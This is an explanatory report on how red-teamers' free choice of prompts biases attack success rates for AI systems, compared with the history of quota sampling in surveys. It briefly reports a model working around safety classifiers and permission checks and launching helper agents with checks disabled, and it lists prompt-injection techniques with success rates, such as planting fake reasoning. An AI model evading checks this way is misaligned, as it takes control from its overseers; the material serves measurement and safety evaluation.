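# How red-teamers' choice of prompts biases estimated failure rates

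## What does a red-team failure rate estimate?

Red-teaming is testing an AI system by trying to make it fail. A red-teamer writes prompts meant to draw out responses the system should not give, such as help with a crime or the contents of someone's private files, and records which prompts worked. NIST, the US standards agency, defines red-teaming in the glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, CSET objects that people use the term for all kinds of AI testing, when it should name one phase of a longer process.

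Red-team attacks come from both people and automated systems. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods. People did the attacking in 38 of them, and the other 190 automated it, often with a language model that writes and revises prompts. The human testers ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals and security practitioners. Developers tend to combine several sources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report issued with the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, covers tests by company staff, outside contractors and an automated attacker, along with a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan assembled from attacks submitted to public competitions. One such competition, described in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), drew 464 red-teamers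 who made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models.

Red-teaming was originally meant to find failures so that someone could fix them, which requires no statistics. Failure rates came later. To measure one, a red-teamer submits prompts to the system, and a judge decides whether each response is a failure, meaning that it breaks a stated rule or standard. The judge may be a person, a simple text-matching rule or another language model. The attack success rate is the number of failures divided by the number of tries.

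The "tries" in a failure rate can be either attempts or attack goals. An attack goal is what the attacker wants, such as a working guide to building a fraudulent website, and a red-teamer may make many attempts at one goal. Suppose a team makes 100 attempts at each of 10 goals, and succeeds exactly once on 5 of the goals and never on the others. The team could accurately report a success rate of 0.5% (5 of 1,000 attempts) or 50% (5 of 10 goals). Published rates for jailbreaking, which means trying to get a system to comply with requests it should refuse, are usually per goal, while Dziemian's competition figures are per attempt.

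### From a description to an estimate

The percentage correctly records what happened in the test. Readers nearly always want to use it to infer something else, such as how often the system will fail next month or whether it is safer than a competitor's. Sampling theory deals with such inferences from tested cases to untested ones, and this report uses a few of its terms throughout.

Suppose a company wants to know how its assistant handled the ten million requests it received in March. Those requests are the target population, the defined set of prompts the rate is meant to describe. The estimand is the exact quantity the company wants to know, here the share of those requests that led to a failure. The sampling frame is the list the company can draw from, here the server log. If a computer picks 5,000 entries at random, each request has a 1 in 2,000 chance of entering the sample, which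 is its inclusion probability. The 5,000 are a probability sample because they were selected at random and every request had a known chance above zero of being picked. The chances need not be equal. The company could draw medical requests at ten times the normal rate and then count each of them a tenth as much.

The company can estimate the failure rate for the whole month because it knows the chance each response had of being sampled. If 1% of the 5,000 sampled responses are failures, the rate for the month is probably between about 0.7% and 1.3%.

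Red-teaming seldom works this way, because red-teamers choose their own prompts and nobody knows how likely they were to choose any given one. Many prompts had no chance of being chosen. This freedom to decide what enters the sample is called discretion. More attempts give a more precise failure rate for the mix of prompts the testers tend to write, but that mix may still differ greatly from the target population. Survey researchers had the same problem when quota interviewers picked their own respondents. The size and direction of discretion's effect on a red-team failure rate depend on what the testers are looking for.

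### What a rate needs before it means anything

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) give the fullest account of these rates as estimates in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, starting with an example from medicine. If 65% of patients in a trial survive three years on a new treatment and 40% do on the old one, those figures describe the patients in the trial. The claim that the new treatment is better is about future patients, and the figures are only evidence for it. Similarly, success rates of 0.65 and 0.40 for two attack methods describe the attacks that were tested, and are only evidence that the first method would work better in other attacks.

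On their account a rate has a definite estimand once its authors have fixed three things, which together make up a probabilistic threat model:

- a success criterion *s*, which settles for any prompt and response whether the response is a failure;
- a goal distribution 𝒟, which specifies the goals of interest and how much each one counts;
- the attack conditions *C*, covering the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

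For a system *L* under given conditions, the simplest estimand is then the probability that a goal *P*, drawn at random from 𝒟, gets a response that meets the criterion:

*a* = Pr[ *s*(*L*(*P*); *P*) = 1 ], with *P* drawn from 𝒟.

None of this is directly available in a test, so testers use a judge in place of *s* and a finite list of prompts in place of 𝒟. Either substitution can introduce error into the estimate.

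A measured failure rate depends heavily on the test conditions. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on a set of harmful requests covering 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the API, with no added instructions, 94.67% of responses were harmless, a failure rate of 5.33%. On the company's consumer site, where a standing set of instructions precedes every conversation, 99.53% were harmless, a failure rate of 0.47%. The underlying model was the same, but its failure rate was about 11 times as high through the API.

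Lists of harmful goals can include requests that the provider's policy allows. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of a provider's policy forbids. Of the ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 0.80 in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and treated them as a finding about the models, but much of that success may reflect the choice of prompts.

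A comparison of two rates must meet two requirements. The first, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands must be quantities that it makes sense to compare. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another fails this requirement, however many patients enrol. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must accurately measure its own estimand. A confidence interval addresses neither requirement because it accounts only for random sampling variation.

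To simplify their analysis of coherence, the Microsoft researchers assume that the test prompts are drawn from 𝒟. That assumption fails when red-teamers choose prompts freely.

### Four quantities behind one percentage

Suppose a developer announces that red-teamers "succeeded 1% of the time". Readers could take the figure for at least four different things.

Readers might take it as the failure rate in ordinary use. The target population is then everything that users send, nearly all of it innocent. Anthropic reports a figure close to this for its own internal use of Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launching helper agents with those checks disabled. Such a rate also depends on what counts as one case. *Measuring the Prevalence of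 Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) weights each item on a platform by how often people see it, so one widely viewed violation counts for more than many that nobody opened.

A security team would more likely want the failure rate among real requests from people trying to misuse the system. Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing kinds of harm becomes reasonable when, for example, the harmful prompts come from actual user interactions. If a system complies with 4% of real harmful requests in one area and 1% in another, the difference describes how it behaves in actual use. If the prompts were invented, the difference may only mean that one list was easier than the other. They liken this to giving a novice's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another.

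Developers usually publish the failure rate over a fixed list of goals at a fixed level of effort. One example is Gray Swan's benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions inside material that an AI agent will read. Anthropic reports that an attacker succeeds against Fable 5.1 on this benchmark in 0.1% of cases with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from competition entries because they worked across many target models. Such rates are useful for comparing models, but they cover only the list, which is not a random sample of the attacks that agents will meet.

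Finally, the result may establish only that a failure exists. This takes one confirmed case and requires no denominator. Dziemian reports that all 13 models in the competition failed at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red-teaming from their criticism because an "existence proof" is not a measurement. A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. The contractor Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards for roughly 74 hours, with more than 6,500 requests, and did not find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that would work across tasks. This is evidence of how hard such a jailbreak is to find, but it does not establish whether one exists.

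A single document gives all these results for the Claude model: under 0.01%, 5.33%, 1.0% and "none found". The largest percentage is more than 500 times the smallest. The results do not contradict one another because they concern different kinds of failure and different populations. For the same reason, none of them can be calculated from the others.

### How the number of attempts changes the quantity

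Even with the goals and the judge held fixed, the effort allowed per goal can decide the result. The one-shot rate is the chance that a single attempt at a goal produces a failure. The best-of-*K* rate is the chance that at least one of *K* attempts does. If each attempt at some goal succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

best-of-*K* rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed the two. Huang and colleagues had proposed an attack that varies the sampling settings a model uses to generate text, and compared it with an older method that searches for an effective change to the prompt. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, they reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for the older one, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

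For the new method, the researchers ran each prompt under 49 settings and collected 8 responses per setting, 392 in all. A scoring model chose the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one. For the older method, they ran 500 steps of optimisation per prompt and then judged a single response. So the new method's 0.89 is in effect a best-of-392 rate, while the older method's 0.31 is a one-shot rate. A goal with a one-shot rate of only 1% has a best-of-392 rate of 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The new method may still be better, but comparing these two rates doesn't show whether it is. The critics suggest that a fairer test would also give the older method 392 tries, using the intermediate prompts that its search produces.

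They then reran the new method on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 with the same 100 prompts, taking 49 responses under each of the 49 settings. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest levels of randomness, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the settings became more random. The two rates can move differently because the best-of-49 rate also depends on how failures are spread across goals. A model that always fails on 20 goals out of 100 and never on the other 80 has a one-shot rate and a best-of-49 rate of 0.2. A model that fails one time in five on every goal has the same one-shot rate, but its best-of-49 rate is above 0.999. More random settings had moved Llama 2 some way from the first pattern towards the second, raising the chance of failure on many goals from almost zero to a small one.

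Simply repeating a prompt can therefore work about as well as a jailbreak method. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat each of the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues, unaltered, 50 times at a high level of randomness and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original comparison had a success rate of 88% on that model, but it was scored by a different judge, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

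The formula above can't safely convert a one-shot rate into a best-of-*K* rate, because goals differ too much in difficulty. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, that rate would have passed 99% at the 24th. Evidently some goals were easy to achieve and others were still not achieved after 200 attempts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming as measurement, therefore recommends that testers report the distribution of success probabilities across prompts, from which anyone can compute the rate at any *K*.

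Developers report failure rates in different ways. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave prompt-injection rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, while OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score on a different evaluation.

### Errors by the judge

The judge adds an error of its own. Let *a* be the true failure rate for the prompts under test. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. For one-shot rates, if these error rates are the same for every prompt, the expected value of the reported rate is

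E(rate) = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both truly fail half the time and a judge that classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly. The estimated failure rates are 0.60 for one system and 0.46 for the other, a gap of 14 percentage points. These estimates would result if the judge had a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.90 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.30 on the first system (0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60), and a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second (0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46).

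*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an imperfect judge pushes low failure rates up and high ones down. If a judge flags 90% of failures and 30% of acceptable responses, it overestimates failure rates below 75% and underestimates those above. When failures are rare, false positives make up almost all of the reported rate. If a system fails on 1 response in 1,000 and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable ones, the reported rate is about 2.1%, some twenty times the true rate. This problem is worst when measuring failures in ordinary use, because they are rare there.

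When both error rates are known, solving the formula for *a* removes the bias:

*a* = (rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the two error rates from a small set of responses with trusted labels, by counting how often the judge agrees with the label. This set has to resemble the responses in the test. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers collected more than 6,000 human labels on responses to five kinds of attack and found that four automatic judges did only slightly better than chance. People labelled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so the result is little evidence of the judges' accuracy on ordinary refusals. It is still a reason not to use an error rate measured on a less adversarial dataset. In one comparison, the attack with the highest raw success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false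 positives.

That attack worked by collecting many responses per goal, which gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a system never fails on some goal, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, independently each time. After 392 responses, the chance that the judge has flagged at least one, and so counts the goal as a successful attack, is again about 98%.

Judge error is separate from the choice of prompts. In the formula, *a* is the failure rate on the tested prompts. A flawless judge would recover *a* exactly, but if red-teamers had picked prompts because they looked likely to work, *a* would still be the failure rate for such prompts.

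## What happened when survey interviewers chose whom to ask?

Statisticians debated whether people should choose their own samples long before anyone red-teamed a language model, and they gathered considerable evidence on what happens when people do. In 1924 the International Statistical Institute appointed a commission on the "representative method", then the term for studying a whole through a part. Yates (1946), in *A Review of Recent Statistical Developments in Sampling and Sampling Surveys*, reprinted the resulting resolution, which accepted two ways of picking a sample. Random selection gives every unit the same chance of inclusion. In purposive selection, an expert picks groups of units that together nearly match the whole on known characteristics. The Institute acknowledged that the precision of a purposive sample often depends on "the discretion used in making the selection", and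 it advised investigators to make the selection at least twice and compare the results.

### Matching the known averages

The Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani soon had to choose between the two. The original sheets of Italy's 1921 census were due to be destroyed, and the pair had to pick about 15% of them to keep for future research. They wanted a sample that represented the country's main demographic, social, economic and geographic characteristics. For practical reasons they selected whole districts, keeping 29 out of 214.

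Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, describes how they chose the districts. They first calculated that 29 districts drawn at random would have only about an 8% chance of coming very close to the national mean income. That seemed too risky, so they deliberately picked districts that together matched Italy's averages on seven known characteristics, including the birth rate. Statisticians call such characteristics controls.

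The averages of the seven controls necessarily matched well, but the averages of other characteristics often matched poorly. Frequency distributions, which record how values spread around the average, matched even worse, including those of the controls. Gini and Galvani came to doubt whether the phrase "a generally representative sample" had any precise meaning.

Neyman explained that matching districts on their average birth rate works only if mean income follows the birth rate in a straight line from district to district. Districts with the right average birth rate should then have about the right average income too. He plotted the two quantities for the Italian districts, and the line was far from straight. When the relation is curved, sets of districts with the right average birth rate can still have quite different average incomes.

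Neyman showed the size of the effect with an invented country of nine districts. The districts form three groups, each with a third of the population, and the control is −1 in the first group, 0 in the second and +1 in the third. In one version, the quantity of interest averages −9, 9 and 9 in the three groups, so its true mean is 3. One sample of four districts draws a seventh of its people from the low group, five-sevenths from the middle and a seventh from the high group. The control averages exactly 0 in this sample, as it does in the country, but the quantity of interest averages 5.14. In another version, the group averages are −9, 0 and 9, which rise in a straight line with the control, and the same four districts give exactly the right answer. When Neyman estimated each group's total separately and added the totals, the error was only 0.08 in both versions, because the estimate no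 longer depended on the shape of the relation between the control and the quantity of interest.

Checking whether the relation is linear requires studying most of the population, which sampling is meant to avoid. Neyman therefore proposed to call a sampling method representative only if it allows a margin of error that holds with a known frequency, whatever the population is like. Random sampling within groups meets this standard. He wrote that purposive selection may sometimes give perfect results, but only because of the investigator's intuition and good luck. He also objected to Gini and Galvani's use of a few large units, comparing it to staking £100 on a single bet when a hundred bets of £1 would be much safer.

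Neyman also objected to a milder use of discretion. Investigators studying farms in Bulgaria had sorted about 5,000 villages into 28 groups and sampled 2% of each group, but within each group they favoured villages that had looked typical in the 1926 census. He argued that this would give a biased picture of how much villages differ from one another, which a user of the data might well want to know.

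His argument won over nearly all official statisticians and social scientists, according to the history *Sample survey theory and methods*. Statisticians in Europe, especially in France, still use the idea of balance for some samples of businesses. They now select the businesses by a chance procedure that also makes the sample's averages match the known population averages. This keeps the benefit of the controls while giving every business a known chance of being selected.

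### Selecting by eye

Gini and Galvani worked from census tables, while statisticians at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, studied how people chose from things in front of them. This mattered to their work because they estimated the growth of whole fields from small samples of plants that someone had to pick.

Rothamsted Research's *Statistical Methods and Results* (1936) summarises the cleanest test, which W. G. Cochran and D. J. Watson ran. Twelve observers chose two shoots by eye from each quarter-metre length of wheat row and measured them, trying to represent the distribution of shoot heights. None of the twelve samples did, and all twelve observers overestimated the mean height.

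The agreement between the observers matters more than their errors. If each had been as likely to err low as high, all twelve would have erred in the same direction about once in 2,000 experiments. Tall shoots were probably easier to notice. Whatever the reason, the observers shared a bias that averaging their estimates couldn't remove. With a hundred observers, the average would have been very precise but still too high.

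A simple rule that took the choice away from the observer did better, though it used no random numbers. In its regular wheat surveys, the station took the two shoots nearest the ends of each quarter-metre, and Cochran and Watson found that this appeared satisfactory.

People who are told to pick at random, instead of trying to be representative, can still produce a biased sample. Yates (1935), in *Some examples of biased sampling*, described three cases in which observers had some freedom of choice, and all three samples were seriously biased. According to the summary in Rothamsted Research's *Statistical Methods and Results* (1935), a person can no more make a truly random selection by free choice than a representative one, so some procedure has to remove the need to choose. Yates made this a rule, and in 1946 he restated it. The qualities of the objects must not influence which ones enter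 the sample, and the observer must have no choice in the matter. He noted that by then statisticians no longer used "at random" to mean "haphazard".

### How a quota sample works

From the 1930s, commercial pollsters relied instead on quota sampling, which is cheap and needs no list of the population. *Quota Sampling as an Alternative to Probability Sampling* (Yang and Banamah, 2014) describes the procedure. The survey organisation picks a few characteristics as quota controls, such as sex, age and social class. It takes each group's share of the population from a census or similar source and multiplies it by the planned sample size. If women over 60 make up 12% of adults, 120 of 1,000 interviews must be with women over 60. The organisation divides these quotas among its interviewers, and each interviewer finds people who fit. If somebody declines, the interviewer asks somebody else.

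Quota sampling differs from stratified sampling only in the last step, where the interviewer picks the 120 women instead of a chance procedure. A retired woman who answers the door in the afternoon, on a street where the interviewer likes working, is far more likely to take part than a woman of the same age with a full-time job, but nobody knows how much more likely. The paper *Representative quota sampling* describes a common suspicion among critics that interviewers look for pleasant respondents and cover as little ground as they can.

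Pollsters hoped that the quotas would keep interviewers' choices from biasing the results. They reasoned that a sample with the right numbers of men and women, young and old, rich and poor should also have roughly the same mix of opinions as the population. Gini and Galvani had hoped for much the same from their seven controls.

### The 1948 election

The US presidential election of 1948 became the best-known test of quota sampling. President Harry Truman, a Democrat, faced the Republican Thomas Dewey. The three leading pollsters, Archibald Crossley, George Gallup and Elmo Roper, all used quotas. *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls* gives their final figures, in per cent, next to the result:

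| | Truman | Dewey | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossley | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Gallup | 44 | 50 | 6 |
| Roper | 38 | 53 | 9 |
| Result | 50 | 45 | 5 |

The polls had Dewey ahead by 5, 6 and 15 points, but he lost by 5, so they overstated his margin by 10, 11 and 20 points.

One explanation is that the interviewers were free to choose whom to ask. *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls* says it was generally accepted that free choice within the quotas favoured Dewey, because Republicans were slightly easier to find and interview. This is plausible, since better-off people were more likely to vote Republican and an interviewer filling a quota might well prefer more comfortable neighbourhoods. But the polling figures can't prove it, because the three polls had something else in common.

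In *It's All About The Sample*, Frankovic, the director of surveys at CBS News, explains that the pollsters stopped interviewing two weeks before the vote. The elections from 1936 to 1944 had persuaded them that autumn campaigns changed few minds, so they assumed that Dewey's early lead would last. If voters moved to Truman in the final two weeks, all three polls would have missed it, however well they had chosen their respondents. A late swing and a Republican tilt in the samples would produce the same errors in the table above.

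People disagreed at the time about why the polls had failed. In a news magazine ten days after the election, Rensis Likert, who ran the Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan, blamed outdated methods. Before the end of the month, Gallup told the press that last-minute shifts among voters were the likely cause. The next election didn't settle the matter. Frankovic reports that the polls of 1952 were more accurate, but by then the pollsters had both changed how they chose respondents and begun polling much closer to election day.

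The Social Science Research Council appointed a committee of inquiry within ten days of the vote. According to Frankovic, the committee found fault with the sampling and recommended that pollsters replace quotas with probability sampling at every stage of selecting respondents. Lusinchi argues that the committee still kept the dispute over sampling from becoming the centre of attention. Social scientists were then trying to persuade Congress to include their disciplines in the planned National Science Foundation, and they were losing. Many of them regarded the sample survey as their best tool, and a public quarrel between users of quotas and advocates of probability sampling would have helped their opponents.

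Frankovic and Lusinchi can both be right, since a committee can recommend a reform without drawing attention to the quarrel behind it. But if Lusinchi is right, the importance the committee gave to each cause partly reflects what was good for social science in 1948, which makes its report a weaker guide to how much of the error came from interviewers' choices. Those choices probably contributed, but nobody can say with confidence that they caused most of the error.

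The polls' earlier record is also somewhat suspect, because a method can be off by several points for years without anyone minding if the races aren't close. Gallup made his name in 1936, when the *Literary Digest*, a magazine with an enormous poll, missed the result by nearly 20 points. Gallup's own error that year was about seven points, which Lusinchi notes was much larger than his error in 1948. Contemporaries still admired his 1936 poll as astoundingly accurate because he had named the right winner.

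Frankovic describes two later cases. Polls before the 1992 British general election predicted a Labour victory, but the Conservatives won by eight points. An inquiry again found problems with the sampling, since many British pollsters had kept using quotas. In the 2004 US election, the exit polls differed from the vote count by more than six points. Interviewers were supposed to approach voters leaving the polling station at a fixed interval, such as every third or every tenth voter. Many of them, especially the younger ones, found this difficult and approached whoever was convenient, often people much like themselves. Interviewers can therefore end up choosing whom to ask even in a survey designed to prevent it.

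### What direct comparisons found

A pollster can check a poll against an election only once every few years, and any error has several possible causes. A few researchers have run a more informative test by comparing a quota sample with a random sample of the same population.

The statistician Alan Stuart, who worked on the best-known of these comparisons, later made two objections to quota sampling in Deming and Stuart's encyclopedia entry *Sample Surveys*. One is selection bias, because people who choose a sample favour some kinds of unit over others, often strongly and without noticing. The other is that nobody can work out the sampling error of a quota sample from the sample itself. The usual formula, which assumes that respondents were chosen at random, gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 interviews in which half the respondents say yes. The formula gives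 the same figure for a quota sample, but nothing guarantees that another team with the same quotas would get a result about that close.

Stuart also thought that people misuse the word "representative". In his view, it describes the process that produces a sample and has no definite meaning when applied to the sample alone. A sample that matches the census on age and sex, or even on a dozen other characteristics, may still differ from the population on an important characteristic that nobody checked.

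Researchers can measure how much quota samples vary by giving several interviewers separate assignments. Such evidence, including the experiment that Claus Moser and Stuart published in 1953, indicates that quota samples have "considerably larger" sampling errors than comparable probability samples. A likely reason is that interviewers fill their quotas in different ways, so the results depend partly on the interviewer.

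Defenders of quotas drew their best evidence from the same experiment. According to Yang and Banamah, Moser and Stuart compared a random-sample survey by the British government with a quota survey of the same population in 1951. The answers were very close on most questions and differed significantly on only a few. Moser and Stuart concluded that quota sampling could give good results at a reasonable cost, although it lacked a sound theory. This close agreement is compatible with the larger errors they also found, because a quota survey may be about right on average for most questions and still vary more from one set of interviewers to the next.

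Cost was always the main argument for quotas. In a comparison by Seymour Sudman, also reported by Yang and Banamah, four quota surveys cost on average about a third as much as six probability surveys. Quota surveys are also faster, because interviewers need not keep going back to a house to find a particular person. Suppose the same money buys either 1,000 random interviews or 3,000 quota interviews, and a quota interview carries twice the sampling variance. For a question that divides people evenly, the standard error is about 1.6 points for the random sample and 1.3 for the quota sample. A bias of one point would still make the quota sample less accurate overall, and more interviews would not reduce that bias. Stuart doubted that the savings made up even for the larger sampling errors, and by the time of the encyclopedia entry he considered the method uneconomical.

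Defenders of quotas also point out that probability samples miss people in practice. Some of the people selected refuse or are never at home, and the problem has grown. Yang and Banamah cite a long-running Michigan survey whose response rate fell from 72% in 1979 to 62% in 1996. If the people who answer differ from those who don't, the sample is biased even though it was selected by chance. Stuart replied that the investigator can at least see the nonresponse and calculate limits on the error it causes. Suppose three-quarters of the selected households respond, and 60% of them have some characteristic. For the survey to be wrong by more than 5 points, the figure among the missing quarter would have to be below 40% or above 80%. A quota survey doesn't allow this calculation, because its interviewers replace everyone who refuses and the final sample looks complete.

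The most detailed comparison comes from the General Social Survey, a large American study of attitudes and behaviour. Its organisers split the 1975 and 1976 surveys in two, with about 750 people in each half each year, and Stephenson (1978) analysed the results in *A Comparison of Full-Probability and Probability-with-Quotas Sampling Techniques*. Neighbourhoods were selected at random for both halves. In the probability half, households were also selected at random, and a computer-generated table determined which member of the household to interview. In the quota half, interviewers started from a set point on a given block, followed a set route, and interviewed people who fitted their quotas for sex, age and employment until the quotas were full.

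The clearest difference was in men's employment, with 66% of men working full-time in the probability half and 52% in the quota half. Women's employment did not differ, because the organisers had set an employment quota for women but not for men. The interviewers found the right number of working women and took whichever men were at home. Households in the quota half were also larger, averaging 2.22 adults against 1.98, since a home with more adults is more likely to have someone suitable in when the interviewer calls.

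The two halves agreed on nearly everything else. Stephenson set aside a handful of variables where he thought the differences were real or came from the questionnaire. Of the 455 comparisons of answers he then made, 23 (5.1%) were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. The probability half also had faults. It was about 58% women, probably because more men refused to take part, while the quotas kept the other half at 52% or 53%. It also seems to have under-represented big cities, where fewer of the selected people responded.

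Stephenson's results favor this particular type of quota, which left interviewers very little discretion. The interviewers of 1948 had more discretion, with no set route or assigned block. Marsh and Scarbrough, in *Testing Nine Hypotheses about Quota Sampling*, write that the American compromise appears to have ended the argument in the United States, while in Britain market researchers kept using quotas and academic and government researchers kept using random samples.

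Having a second year of data also kept Stephenson from wrongly concluding that quota interviewers avoid people of high status. In 1975 the probability half ranked higher than the quota half on almost every measure of education, income and occupation, but in 1976 the difference reversed. More of the prosperous neighbourhoods had happened to fall into the probability half in the first year and into the quota half in the second.

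Later comparisons were smaller. In the western suburbs of Sydney in 1986 and 1987, Cumming found significant differences on 3 of 15 questions and judged quota sampling an acceptable substitute for random sampling. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such difference on average, but the two questionnaires also differed greatly in length, which may have affected the answers. Yang and Banamah compared a quota sample with a random sample of 40 people in a 312-member student society. Of those 40, 27 eventually replied. The survey's topic influenced who responded, and the averages changed as reminders brought in more people. Yang and Banamah concluded that quotas are not an acceptable alternative, though 27 replies are too few to support much of a conclusion in either direction.

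### How far the comparison with red-teaming goes

A red-team manager who asks for 50 prompts in each of ten categories of harm has set quotas. Testers choose freely within each category, as the interviewers did, so the probability of any given prompt being included is unknown and Stuart's two objections apply. The finished set will have the planned balance of topics but may be badly unbalanced in language, length, technical difficulty or number of conversational turns, just as the General Social Survey had the right number of working women but too few working men. Adding quotas for these characteristics would help only with those characteristics.

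The wheat experiment suggests that adding testers will not cancel a bias they share. Testers read the same papers and swap the same tricks, so their choices are likely to lean in the same direction. A competition with hundreds of entrants, such as the one Dziemian described, covers more ground than a team of five, but its size alone does not remove this bias. Asking testers for "typical" or "random" prompts would not do much good either. The Rothamsted observers and the 1948 interviewers were trying to be representative, and their samples were still biased.

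Quota interviewers looked for people who were easy to reach. Whether a man is at home in the afternoon has little to do with his views on most subjects, which is probably why quota samples so often gave the right answers. Red-teamers usually aren't trying to choose representative prompts. They look for prompts that will make the system fail, and failure is what the rate is supposed to measure. The nearest equivalent in polling would be an interviewer who earned a bonus for every Dewey voter. The good record of quota samples on most questions is therefore no reason to expect small errors from red-teaming.

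The practical case for quotas is also weaker for prompts than for people. Random sampling of people is expensive because interviewers have to find them at home and persuade them to talk. Past prompts are already in server logs, so sampling them at random takes little work beyond judging the responses. Attacks that nobody has tried are much harder to sample, because no list of them exists.

Pollsters could also check their samples against a census and, every few years, their forecasts against an election. Red-teamers have no census of harmful prompts. Incidents in real use reveal some of the failures that testing missed, but not the total number of attempts, so red-teamers can't use them to tell whether a reported rate of 1% should have been 0.1% or 10%.

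## How do red-teamers decide what to try?

A red-teamer testing a chatbot has to choose a subject, wording, language and technique. If the attempt fails, the tester can repeat it, reword it or try something easier. In many exercises the tester also chooses which attempts to submit for judging. Organisers make some of these choices in advance. The rest depend on what testers know, what they expect to work, and often how the organisers pay them.

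### Topics

The best early record is Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), which describes 38,961 attacks that 324 American crowdworkers made on the company's early models. The researchers asked the workers to "make the AI behave badly" and suggested a few topics, but mostly left the subject open to encourage creativity. They also invited workers to stay within their own tolerance for unpleasant material.

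About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Reviewers tagged each of 1,000 randomly sampled attacks with up to two of 20 topics. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent misconduct such as lying or cheating. Child abuse, self-harm, and terrorism came up less often. The researchers saw no attacks involving code, although the models had learned some Python. Anthropic's own staff had found that one model would produce offensive material if they asked it to play a malevolent character, but the crowdworkers' data contains no attacks of this kind.

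Paying workers by the conversation probably made the data more repetitive. Anthropic recruited 307 of the workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid them $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations they completed. Some saved time by using a template in which they asked for an insulting term that began with a given letter and described a given group, then changed the letter and the group. A worker could make many attacks this way without considering whether any was useful.

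The workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. That figure depends partly on which models they attacked, since 46% of the attacks went to a single model that Anthropic wanted training data from. Ganguli and colleagues also checked whether the most prolific or most skilled workers had distorted their comparison of models, and the main results held. Anthropic had assigned workers to models at random, which makes the comparison more trustworthy. Random assignment doesn't make the 35% figure more trustworthy, though, because it might have been quite different if the workers had thought of using role-play or code.

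*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises from this period, including Anthropic's, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. Organisers often described the goal loosely, hoping testers would explore many risks. Crowds with little time tended to stay in areas where harmful output was easy to get, and harder areas may have gone completely untested. This finding rests largely on Anthropic's exercise, so it doesn't independently confirm what happened there. Subject experts usually had more time and fewer restrictions, and they explored different risks in more depth. The survey also found no common standard for reporting. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were published for only three of the six exercises, so outsiders often can't tell what the testers skipped.

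### Wording, language and technique

Newer competitions record much more about each attempt. In Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition, for example, 464 entrants had to make an AI agent do something harmful, usually without its final answer revealing the attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, used language models to label the techniques in the attempts. They identified 27 techniques, and the average attempt combined about four. Gray Swan reran the competition repeatedly up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

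| Technique | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a supposedly valid reason for the harmful action | 138,511 | 3.5% |
| Redefining words so that the action sounds harmless | 34,273 | 1.9% |
| Planting fake reasoning for the agent to follow | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Using other languages | 1,550 | 1.9% |
| Appealing to emotion | 1,152 | 1.6% |

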